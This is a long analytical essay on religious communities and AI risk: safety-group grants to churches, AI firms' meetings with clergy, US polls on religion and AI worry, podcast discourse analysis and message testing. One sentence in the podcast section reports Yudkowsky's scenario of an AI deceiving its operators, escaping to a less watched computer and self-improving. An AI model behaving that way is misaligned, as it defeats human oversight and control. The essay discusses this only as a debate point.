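The institute's work with believers began before the letter to Trump. In *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, it says that about 84% of people belong to a traditional religion, but religious views are largely missing from discussions of AI strategy. Its staff have worked with Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria, African bishops in Nairobi and Hindu leaders in India. At a Vatican forum in October 2024, Tegmark asked the Catholic Church to distinguish helpful tools from the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god".

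Influence could also run the other way. In September 2025 Benanti assembled a group at the Vatican that included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark. They appealed to Pope Leo for "moral red lines", including a ban on developing superintelligence. Benanti signed the institute's public statement the following month.

The institute then offered larger sums through its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which set aside up to $1.5 million for grants of $30,000 to $300,000. The 16 winning projects include a podcast and training sessions by the evangelical website The Gospel Coalition, and a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa. Others will work with Reform rabbis, Orthodox scholars and a network of about 350 churches. Recipients may not use the money for lobbying.

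Separately, the institute paid for courses for evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques near San Francisco and Seattle. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025), from the organisations that wrote the courses, explains that clergy are among the most trusted people in many communities but lack good material on AI. The courses give congregations that material and let the institute reach people who would probably never read a safety group's website. By November 2026 the Muslim course, available through *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* (2026), had a five-unit handbook.

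### Whether safety groups use believers as messengers

A sceptic could say that a secular movement found its conclusions unpopular and hired trusted people to repeat them. The grant rules partly support this. Applicants had to propose "red lines" that AI developers must not cross, and the institute gave Moore's sentence about uncontrollable machines as an example. The institute also referred applicants to its own position on AI so they could check whether they agreed with it.

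The institute replies that it wants religious groups to express their own concerns and that each group decides its own red lines. Groups do seem free to choose their own reasons and priorities. An Orthodox theologian and a Reform rabbi can use the money to develop quite different arguments about work or family life. But a group that wanted to build superintelligence as an act of co-creation with God would have had much less chance of a grant.

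Funding also can't explain all the agreement, because the Southern Baptists said in 2019, long before these grants, that humans must keep moral responsibility for AI. The grants matter most when someone counts supporters, because groups with the same funder are not fully independent.

The issue of honesty came up more directly on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user proposed a website to persuade Christians that AI is dangerous by connecting it with the Antichrist. One supporter of religious outreach pointed out that there are 800 million to a billion evangelicals, whom the AI industry largely ignores, but he doubted that the Antichrist would interest many people outside that group.

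Christians on the forum objected. One, who grew up evangelical and became Catholic, said that such a website would have made the danger less believable. People can already claim to be Jesus, they argued, so a chatbot that did so would hardly prove that the end times had come, and many evangelicals have learned to distrust people who tie current events to Revelation. They also thought it dishonest to steer religious beliefs one doesn't share towards a convenient conclusion. Another Christian noted that believers who study the end times often expect a battle with a personal Satan, whereas a murderous AI would seem more like a giant meteor.

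The user thanked them and promised to think seriously about dropping the idea. One person's proposal is weak evidence about effective altruists in general, especially since the critics were using the same forum. Their objection is still a useful test for other alliances. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who preached on AI and Revelation, believed what he told his congregation, whereas an atheist who used the same prophecy to frighten Christians would be deceiving them, even if the danger were real.

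Moore and Rodriguez pass this test if they believe what they wrote, and the institute was open about hosting their letter. A secular group can honestly tell a church what researchers have found and ask what the church's teaching implies. Clergy who speak with a safety group's funding would help listeners by saying so at the time.

### Anthropic at the Vatican

When Pope Leo presented his encyclical on AI on 25 May 2026, Chris Olah of Anthropic was one of the speakers. Olah grew up in Toronto as a devout evangelical and later became an atheist, according to Fortune (2026). He told the audience that people who think computer scientists should handle AI by themselves "are mistaken".

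Olah's reason was that AI companies face incentives, such as competition and financial pressure, that influence even well-meaning people. In the Vatican's copy of the speech, Olah (2026) asked for critics who would tell the companies when they were failing and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Executives rarely say this in public. Like Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, it gave outsiders a reason to trust Anthropic less.

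The speech also revealed a disagreement between Olah and the Vatican. Olah said that his team had found states inside AI models that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant. That leaves open a possibility the Vatican had rejected in teaching that AI does not think. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *RTMH* that Olah endorsed the encyclical while disagreeing with its central point.

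For the Church, Olah's presence showed that a leading company took its teaching seriously. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* traces such contacts to talks almost a decade ago between Church leaders and executives from firms including Google. Anthropic was able to present itself to a respected audience as a company that wants criticism. Leo conceded little in return, since he used the same event to say that AI needed to be "disarmed".

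### AI companies consult clergy

Anthropic and OpenAI had already met religious leaders in New York that spring, at a roundtable on a proposed "Faith-AI Covenant". Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint groups took part. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who helped lead the project, wants companies to accept a common set of principles. She argued that regulation can't keep up with AI and that religious leaders have experience giving moral guidance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026).

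The companies hope for help teaching chatbots right from wrong, and religious leaders get a chance to influence products their members use. Clergy and ethicists helped with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The company has said it met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane criticises the companies for assuming that a religion is a rule book from which someone can extract moral principles. That assumption fits Christianity, Judaism and Islam better than faiths whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, but followers of a tradition that forbids alcohol and followers of one that uses wine in worship would not recognise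 their views in any average of the two.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, left a meeting at Anthropic with a better impression, finding the staff more curious and rigorous than those at other technology companies. Staff explained their models in plain language, and Christians from several denominations then discussed questions ranging from the soul to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot.

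### Whether companies borrow moral authority

Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called these consultations a distraction "at best". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that companies ask how to make a product good when people should first ask whether anyone ought to build it. A pastor who helps improve a chatbot's answers on grief may make the whole enterprise look more acceptable without having any say in it.

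Brian Boyd, who works with US religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach, but also a moral obligation they had recognised late and, among some staff, sincere questioning. As with the Baptists and bootleggers, people can come to the same meeting for sincere or selfish reasons. Their motives matter less than whether a company ever makes a costly change because religious advisers asked for it, and slight revisions to a chatbot's tone would not count for much.

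According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), Anthropic brought in dozens of religious scholars for private meetings, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and required them to keep important parts of many conversations confidential. The company also used the meetings to argue that Claude could be conscious. A firm has legitimate reasons to protect unreleased products, but scholars who cannot repeat what they heard will struggle to be the critics Olah asked for, and the public can't tell whether anyone listened to them.

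Clergy can also meet without an invitation from a company. The US Catholic bishops formed a task force on AI and talked to technology leaders in September 2026 (Gina Christian, 2026, *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*). In October, San Francisco pastors, rabbis and ministers discussed AI at a meeting closed to the press (Pho, 2026, *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons*). Privacy may help clergy speak frankly. A body like the bishops' task force is better placed to criticise AI companies than a panel of invited guests, because the bishops choose its members and can publish its conclusions.

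## What opinion polls show about religion and concern over AI

Pastors and bishops who sign letters about AI lead millions of believers, and polls are the best available guide to what those believers think. Most of the relevant polling has been done in the United States, where majorities of both religious people and atheists worry about AI. Religion seems to make more difference when pollsters ask about the future of Christianity, and pastors are more worried than their congregations.

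### Concern among all Americans

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. For *Attitudes about AI* (2026), it surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

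Concern rose suddenly and then levelled off. The share of respondents who were "more concerned" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It reached 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

The question doesn't distinguish between different concerns about AI. Jobs are probably a large part of it, since 71% of the same respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm to society more directly. In this Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026).

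These figures are a baseline for judging whether a religious group is unusually worried. They and the religious polls below predate the attack on Hugging Face and the insiders' warnings of September 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

### Christians who see both promise and danger

Barna, a company that specialises in research on American Christianity, surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025. In Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, 57% of practising Christians agreed that AI is a threat, the same share as among all adults. Barna normally uses "practising" for Christians who go to church at least monthly and say their faith is very important to them.

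Practising Christians, however, were more hopeful than other people. Among them, 62% said AI was making the world a better place, compared with 53% of all adults. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to say AI was improving their own lives.

Barna then sorted respondents into four groups using two scores. The opportunity score combined the statements that AI is improving the world and that it is improving one's own life. The risk score combined the statements that AI is a threat and that it creates more problems than it solves. Among practising Christians, 19% scored high on both, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith.

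The category excludes some people who said both that AI was improving their lives and that it was a threat. Among practising Christians, 66% said the first and 57% said the second. Those figures add up to 123%, so at least 23% must have said both, but only 19% qualified for the category.

Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, concluded that deeper involvement in faith goes with a stronger sense that AI is "both promising and problematic". Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Two of Barna's statements praise AI and two criticise it, so these people would also fall into the high-opportunity, high-risk group. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and would benefit if Christians were open to AI, so it would be useful to see whether another pollster gets the same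 result.

### The gap between pastors and congregations

In December 2025 Barna put the same statements to 442 Protestant pastors. The pastors were somewhat less hopeful than practising Christians and much more worried:

| Statement | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat | 57% | 72% |
| AI is biased | 54% | 79% |
| AI is making the world a better place | 62% | 55% |
| AI is improving my life | 66% | 59% |

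The 15-point gap between pastors and practising Christians over whether AI is a threat is probably too large to be due to chance. But the two groups aren't fully comparable, because the practising Christians, unlike the pastors, were not all Protestants.

Concern about job security does not explain the pastors' worry well. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), which uses the same two surveys, pastors were less likely than practising Christians to be concerned about AI replacing spiritual leaders (63% against 72%). They were more likely to be concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture (94% against 83%) and about AI acting as a replacement for God (79% against 65%).

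Familiarity with AI may explain more of the difference in concern. Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI* (2026) reports that practising Christians use AI more often than their pastors do, and people who use AI tend to worry about it less. Using AI could reduce worry, or people who are less worried could be more willing to use it. Among practising Christians, 48% would trust AI to help them grow spiritually, compared with 12% of pastors.

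Pastors also have professional reasons to notice mistakes. Lifeway Research, a Southern Baptist polling organisation, asked Protestant pastors about using AI in ministry. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that 84% worried that AI-generated material would contain errors they had to correct, and 55% were concerned that God has always shared his word through people and AI is not a person. A pastor who calls AI a threat may therefore be thinking of an invented Bible quotation rather than a machine that escapes control. Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* (November 2026) reports that most pastors don't want AI to avoid difficult theological questions altogether, so their caution is not a complete rejection of the technology.

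Given this gap, clergy who sign appeals such as the evangelical letter to President Trump are likely to be more alarmed about AI than the people they lead, though a majority of those people also call AI a threat.

### Fear for the faith

From 2 to 7 September 2025, Lifeway Research asked 1,200 American Protestants who attend church at least once a month how far they agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity." Lifeway's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 61% agreed, 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure.

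Churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were more likely to agree (67%) than those without them (55%). Lifeway counted people as evangelical in belief only if they strongly agreed with four statements, including that the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe. This definition could select people who tend to agree with any statement. But the same group was less likely than other churchgoers to agree that there is nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to prepare sermons (40% against 49%), so a tendency to agree can't fully explain the difference.

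Someone can worry about AI's influence on Christianity without having other worries about AI. A Baptist might fear that teenagers will take their doubts to a chatbot instead of a youth pastor, but think that talk of AI takeover is silly. An atheist might fear extinction but welcome AI weakening the churches. Lifeway surveyed only churchgoers, so its figures can't show whether religious people worry more than others about AI in general.

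People who worry about AI's influence on Christianity don't necessarily want their church to discuss it. Among churchgoers, 42% agreed that they would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, and 43% disagreed. About half of those under 50 wanted such a sermon, compared with a third of those 65 or over.

### General worry, by religion

Rasmussen Reports, an American polling company, and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked a broader question. Between 30 April and 4 May 2025, they told 1,067 likely voters that AI was becoming a much more important part of the economy and society, then asked, "How concerned are you about AI?" The table shows the respondents who were very or somewhat concerned, from Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

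| Group | Number of people | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 1,067 | 72% |
| Evangelical Christians | 189 | 69% |
| Protestants | 211 | 77% |
| Catholics | 256 | 73% |
| Jews | 56 | 70% |
| Muslims | 16 | 74% |
| Atheists | 90 | 71% |
| Other | 249 | 68% |
| Aged 18–29 | 139 | 63% |
| Aged 65 or over | 288 | 82% |
| Democrats | 373 | 74% |
| Republicans | 352 | 70% |
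| Men | 512 | 69% |
| Women | 555 | 75% |
| High school diploma | 214 | 65% |
| College degree | 395 | 76% |

Evangelicals and atheists gave almost the same answer. Even the eight-point difference between evangelicals and people who chose "Protestant" could be due to chance, since in a random sample of 189 people, a figure of 69% could easily be six or seven points too high or too low. The 16 Muslims polled are far too few to support any conclusion about American Muslims. Age groups differed much more, with 19 points between the youngest and oldest voters.

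Rasmussen also asked whether AI would be used more to empower people or to control them over the next decade. Half of the atheists and 45% of the evangelicals expected control. The fear that AI will be used to control people, which John Lennox bases on Revelation, is therefore at least as common among atheists, who presumably reject Revelation, as among evangelicals.

### Belief in extinction

An older poll suggested a stronger link with religion. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* reported on a survey it had commissioned from Ipsos. According to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*, 22% disagreed that AI threatens humanity's future and 17% were unsure. Among evangelicals, 32% "strongly" agreed that it does, compared with 24% of other Christians.

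Reuters described the 61% as people who believe AI *could* threaten civilisation. Business Insider described them as believing that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", which is a much stronger claim, because a person can think AI could threaten civilisation without expecting it to.

The Argument, an American political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% thought it likely. Only 6% named AI as one of the two issues most important to them.

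Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two priorities. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two, so more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction prioritized something else. Most of the 6% who prioritized AI did not think extinction likely, and presumably cared about jobs, children or some other effect.

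Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Some respondents may also have said "likely" without much thought, since the answer commits them to nothing. Others may believe it but doubt that any politician can help, or have more immediate worries, such as paying the rent. In a separate poll covering 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th but had risen faster than any other issue, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*.

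Asking voters whether extinction is "likely" can also miss how worried they are. A voter who puts the chance at 10%, twice the median estimate of AI researchers in 2023, would probably call it unlikely but could reasonably be terrified.

The Argument's published summary does not break down results by religion. Lifeway's 67% does not show that evangelicals are especially likely to expect extinction, nor does the 27% show that those voters would support a campaign against superintelligence.

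### Age, party, education and sex

Religious and non-religious Americans also differ in other ways, such as age, and those differences can create or hide a gap in how much the two groups worry about AI. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose that 80% of people over 50 and 60% of younger people worry about AI, whatever their religion. If 70% of churchgoers are over 50 but only 40% of other people are, then 74% of churchgoers and 68% of the others will be worried, and the gap will be due entirely to age.

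American Christians are older on average than Americans with no religion, so age matters, but its effect depends on the question. Older voters were the most likely to tell Rasmussen they were concerned. Barna found the reverse with its risk score, which was high for 38% of Generation Z (the youngest adults) and 34% of Millennials but only 6% of Baby Boomers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also reports growing worry among the young.

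Age would therefore make Christians look more worried in Rasmussen's poll and less worried in Barna's. It is also unlikely to explain why practising Christians so often scored high on both opportunity and risk. Only 2% of Boomers scored high on both, compared with 20% of Millennials, so an older population should have had fewer such people. Barna's practising Christians may have been unusually young, or religion itself may be connected with holding both views.

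Party affiliation is a plausible explanation for the evangelical result in 2023. White evangelicals mostly vote Republican, and that year 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. The party gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Party can no longer explain much about general concern, though it may still affect which remedies people accept.

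Women are more religious than men on average and were more concerned about AI in Rasmussen's poll, which would make religious groups look slightly more worried. The pattern for education is less consistent. College graduates were more concerned than people with only a high school diploma in Rasmussen's poll, but in Lifeway's they were less worried about AI's effect on Christianity than churchgoers who had attended college without graduating (56% compared with 67%). That gap is nearly as large as the one between churchgoers with and without evangelical beliefs.

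Few pollsters compare religious and non-religious people of the same age, sex, party and education, though a large sample would let them do so. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, breaks down the answers by party, age and use of AI, but not by religion.

### Studies that adjust for these differences

Academic researchers usually handle confounding with regression, which estimates how much each trait matters when the others stay the same. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) applies it to a May 2024 survey of 1,330 US adults. The researchers asked how worried people were about eight possibilities, including faked election recordings, robot carers and conscious robots, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

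Concern about AI rose by 0.08 points with each step up a seven-point scale of religiosity, so the most religious people were about half a point more concerned than the least religious. Women were 0.27 points more concerned than men, and party made no clear difference. Although more religious people were more concerned, religiosity had no clear effect on support for further AI development.

Palm and colleagues measured age, but their main table of results shows no estimate for it. They held trust in science constant, so if religion makes some people trust science less and this makes them worry about AI, the figure of 0.08 leaves out that part of religion's influence.

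In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reported a smaller study that asked 403 Americans about 16 dangers in October 2025. Religiosity, age, education and politics did not predict overall concern. Being a woman and being "spiritual" did, but only slightly, and all the traits together accounted for 8% of the variation in concern. Religious people often call themselves spiritual too, so a model that includes both traits may attribute some of religion's effect to spirituality.

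*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports a clearer connection. In its two surveys, one of 1,021 people in Chile and the other of 411 religious Americans, more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. The American survey also tested possible reasons, including belief that God created humans in his image and an aversion to "playing God", which theologians discuss as overreach. Since everyone in that survey was religious, it compared more devout people with less devout ones, not believers with atheists.

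Religious people can also be more willing to consult AI. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025 and found that more religious people sought moral advice from chatbots more often. This seemed to be mainly because they sought moral advice more often from everyone, including secular sources. The finding is compatible with the evidence of worry, since people who ask chatbots for moral advice may still fear what chatbots will do to their church.

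The results also depend on the question asked. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning AI that has experiences of its own, even after accounting for age, gender, politics and use of AI. But believers may have a special objection to machines with something like a mind. Together, the studies suggest that religion adds a little to some worries about AI but has no consistent effect on worry in general.

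### Believers in the end times

According to Pew Research Center, 39% of US adults say "we are living in the end times", including 63% of evangelical Protestants and 76% of members of historically Black Protestant churches, but only 23% of people with no religious affiliation. Yet evangelicals were not much more concerned about AI than atheists were in Rasmussen's poll, which suggests that belief in the end times does not lead directly to fear of AI.

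Religion may have more influence on what people want to do about risks. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports on a survey of 1,409 US adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. Nearly a third of respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime. Respondents who thought humans would cause the end saw global risks as more serious, while those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme action to prevent disaster.

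This is only thin evidence that churches are unlikely to campaign against superintelligence. Each participant considered one of five kinds of risk, chosen at random, and unregulated AI was an example of only one kind. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, adds that the "extreme" actions included martial law and spending a massive part of the national budget. A Baptist who rejects martial law might still welcome inspections of AI companies.

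### Outside the United States

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it than in the United States. Countries differ in wealth, politics and experience of technology as well as in religion, so comparing national averages can't show how religion affects concern.

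Rice and Wu's *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* uses better data, with answers from 32,330 adults in 20 economies and a measure of each person's religiousness. The share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43.4% to 84.5% across economies. But Pew collected the data before ChatGPT came out, and a question about whether AI is good for society can't distinguish people who fear for their religious faith from those who fear human extinction.

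The evidence from Poland is mixed. Palm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fel and Kozak in which strongly religious Polish students were more prone to fear AI. But Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate and slightly positive feelings about AI, while non-believers had the most intense and varied feelings.

Chile and Poland are both historically Catholic countries, and American samples contain very few people from non-Christian faiths. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 people, including eight Muslims, seven Hindus and six Buddhists. Samples that small can't show whether most Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists worry about AI, or whether they share the views of their scholars and clergy on it.

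## What analyses of debates and tests of messages show

Polls measure how many people worry about AI, but they can't show which arguments people have heard or which would change their minds. Researchers study the arguments by analysing what speakers say in public. They test what persuades people by showing volunteers different messages and comparing the responses.

### How researchers analyse a debate

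In discourse analysis, a researcher collects texts on a subject, labels the claims in them according to a set of rules (coding), and then counts or interprets the labels. Counting works on large collections, and other people can check it. Interpretation can pick up irony and unstated assumptions, but it depends more on the analyst's own views.

Salla Westerstrand and colleagues took the interpretive approach in a 2024 critical analysis of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. They drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone making a serious statement implicitly claims that it is true, that they mean it and that it is morally right. They found the extinction argument weak on all three counts, and feared that it would let the economic interests of a few people steer AI development. Their judgment that it was weak on truth is now dated, because researchers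 had little experience of AI agents in 2024. Their doubts about sincerity would be hard to apply to Jacob Coxon, who gave up his career over the danger.

### Where podcast guests disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, counted claims on a much larger scale. They used the podcast of Lex Fridman, an American AI researcher who interviews scientists, executives and writers for hours at a time. Their method had five steps:

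1. They obtained transcripts of 491 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.
2. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third model combined the summaries.
3. The models broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. A premise could be a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The models also filled in premises that a speaker had left unstated.
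4. They labelled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
5. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. If one person could not hold both, they looked for the premises on which the two arguments clashed.

The fifth step separates root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled something else. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun told Fridman that superintelligence would arrive gradually, so developers could add safeguards at each stage. Roman Yampolskiy, the safety researcher who criticised sceptics' motives, compared permanent control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine. Both men considered extinction unacceptable, but Koçak and colleagues found seven disagreements between them, of which only three were roots: whether progress will be gradual enough for safeguards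 to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance.

The table gives the share of root disagreements of each kind in three debates. The figures in brackets are the shares expected if speakers disagreed equally often about every kind of premise they used.

| Kind of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
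|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Present or past facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitions | 4% (5%) | 0% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements about extinction concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and only about a ninth concerned values, so evidence could narrow the dispute without anyone changing their religion. These proportions fit Bristow and colleagues' account of the quarrel between the safety and ethics communities. Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether a machine can offer real friendship, but that debate was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

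The method has weaknesses. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against the summaries rather than the original conversations, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries. The models also had to guess the 42.5% of value judgements that speakers left unstated. Fridman chooses his guests, many of whom work in technology. A collection of sermons would probably contain more disagreement about values.

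### Speakers' backgrounds and the charge of religion

Koçak and colleagues also listed the causal arguments on each side of the extinction debate, 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic. Only one speaker made the optimistic argument that fear of AI resembles a religion. That speaker said that people who predict doom invent a mechanism when asked for one, and that their belief does harm when it controls regulation. By comparison, ten speakers argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and eight argued that the danger lay in human misuse of AI.

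Marc Andreessen's argument also uses the comparison with religion as a premise. As the researchers reconstruct it, he regards untestable claims as religious speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described to Fridman a specific sequence in which an AI system deceives its operators, escapes to a less closely watched computer and improves itself there. Their disagreement therefore stemmed partly from whether arguments about AI risk can be tested. Laboratory tests weaken Andreessen's objection, as they did Maciej Cegłowski's.

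These counts cover reasons, so they could miss a guest who called someone a cultist in passing. Journalists may also report the comparison to religion more often than podcast guests make it. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk in public, cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

The researchers coded speakers by profession and sex but not by religion. Across all AI topics, business leaders were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions, and women were less likely than men. Opinion polls show the opposite pattern for women and men, so the women Fridman interviews are probably not typical of women in general.

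### Which messages people find compelling

An argument common among experts may still not move the public. On 20 and 21 October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to see which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking for the most and least compelling of four messages.

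A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in this test. If people had chosen one as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, its score would be 700 / 3,500, or 0.2. A score of zero means that people chose the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

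Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

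Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, suggest that people avoid thinking about death. They acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation for AI, and it does not fully fit their results, since weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death. Alternatively, people may find extinction less likely than losing a job.

The test ranks 18 messages against each other, so a warning of extinction could come last and still persuade people. It also relies on people to predict what would persuade them. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore attract attention more easily than petition signatures.

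Campaigners may not have to choose one theme. In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the attack on Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and a proper test would compare this order with others.

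A longer argument can also persuade people when a slogan does not. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, 60% of those who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The survey had no comparison group and the respondents had chosen to attend, but it is some evidence that newcomers can take the risk of extinction seriously if they hear the reasons.

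### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* repeated the complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

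Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the best evidence that such headlines distract from those harms. But the researchers tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

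This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about whether the warnings divert money and regulators' time, since a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both kinds of risk, even if people worry about both. Years of news coverage could also have a different effect from five headlines. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

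### Quotations without names

A poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026 seems at first to show that Americans trust the pope on AI far more than they trust Yudkowsky. YouGov asked whether people agreed with five lightly edited statements:

| Source of the statement | What it claimed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean | 83% |
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | AI will open up ways of doing things that people can't yet imagine | 65% |
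| Pope Leo XIV | People can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for love | 61% |
| Sam Altman | AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did | 54% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% |

The poll can't measure trust in the speakers, because YouGov did not tell respondents who made the statements. The statements also make very different claims. Leo's more popular statement describes something AI lacks and predicts no harm, so an optimist and a pessimist could both accept it. Yudkowsky's predicts that everyone will die, so even a person who put the chance at 30% would have to disagree with it. Agreement with Leo's two statements differed by 22 points.

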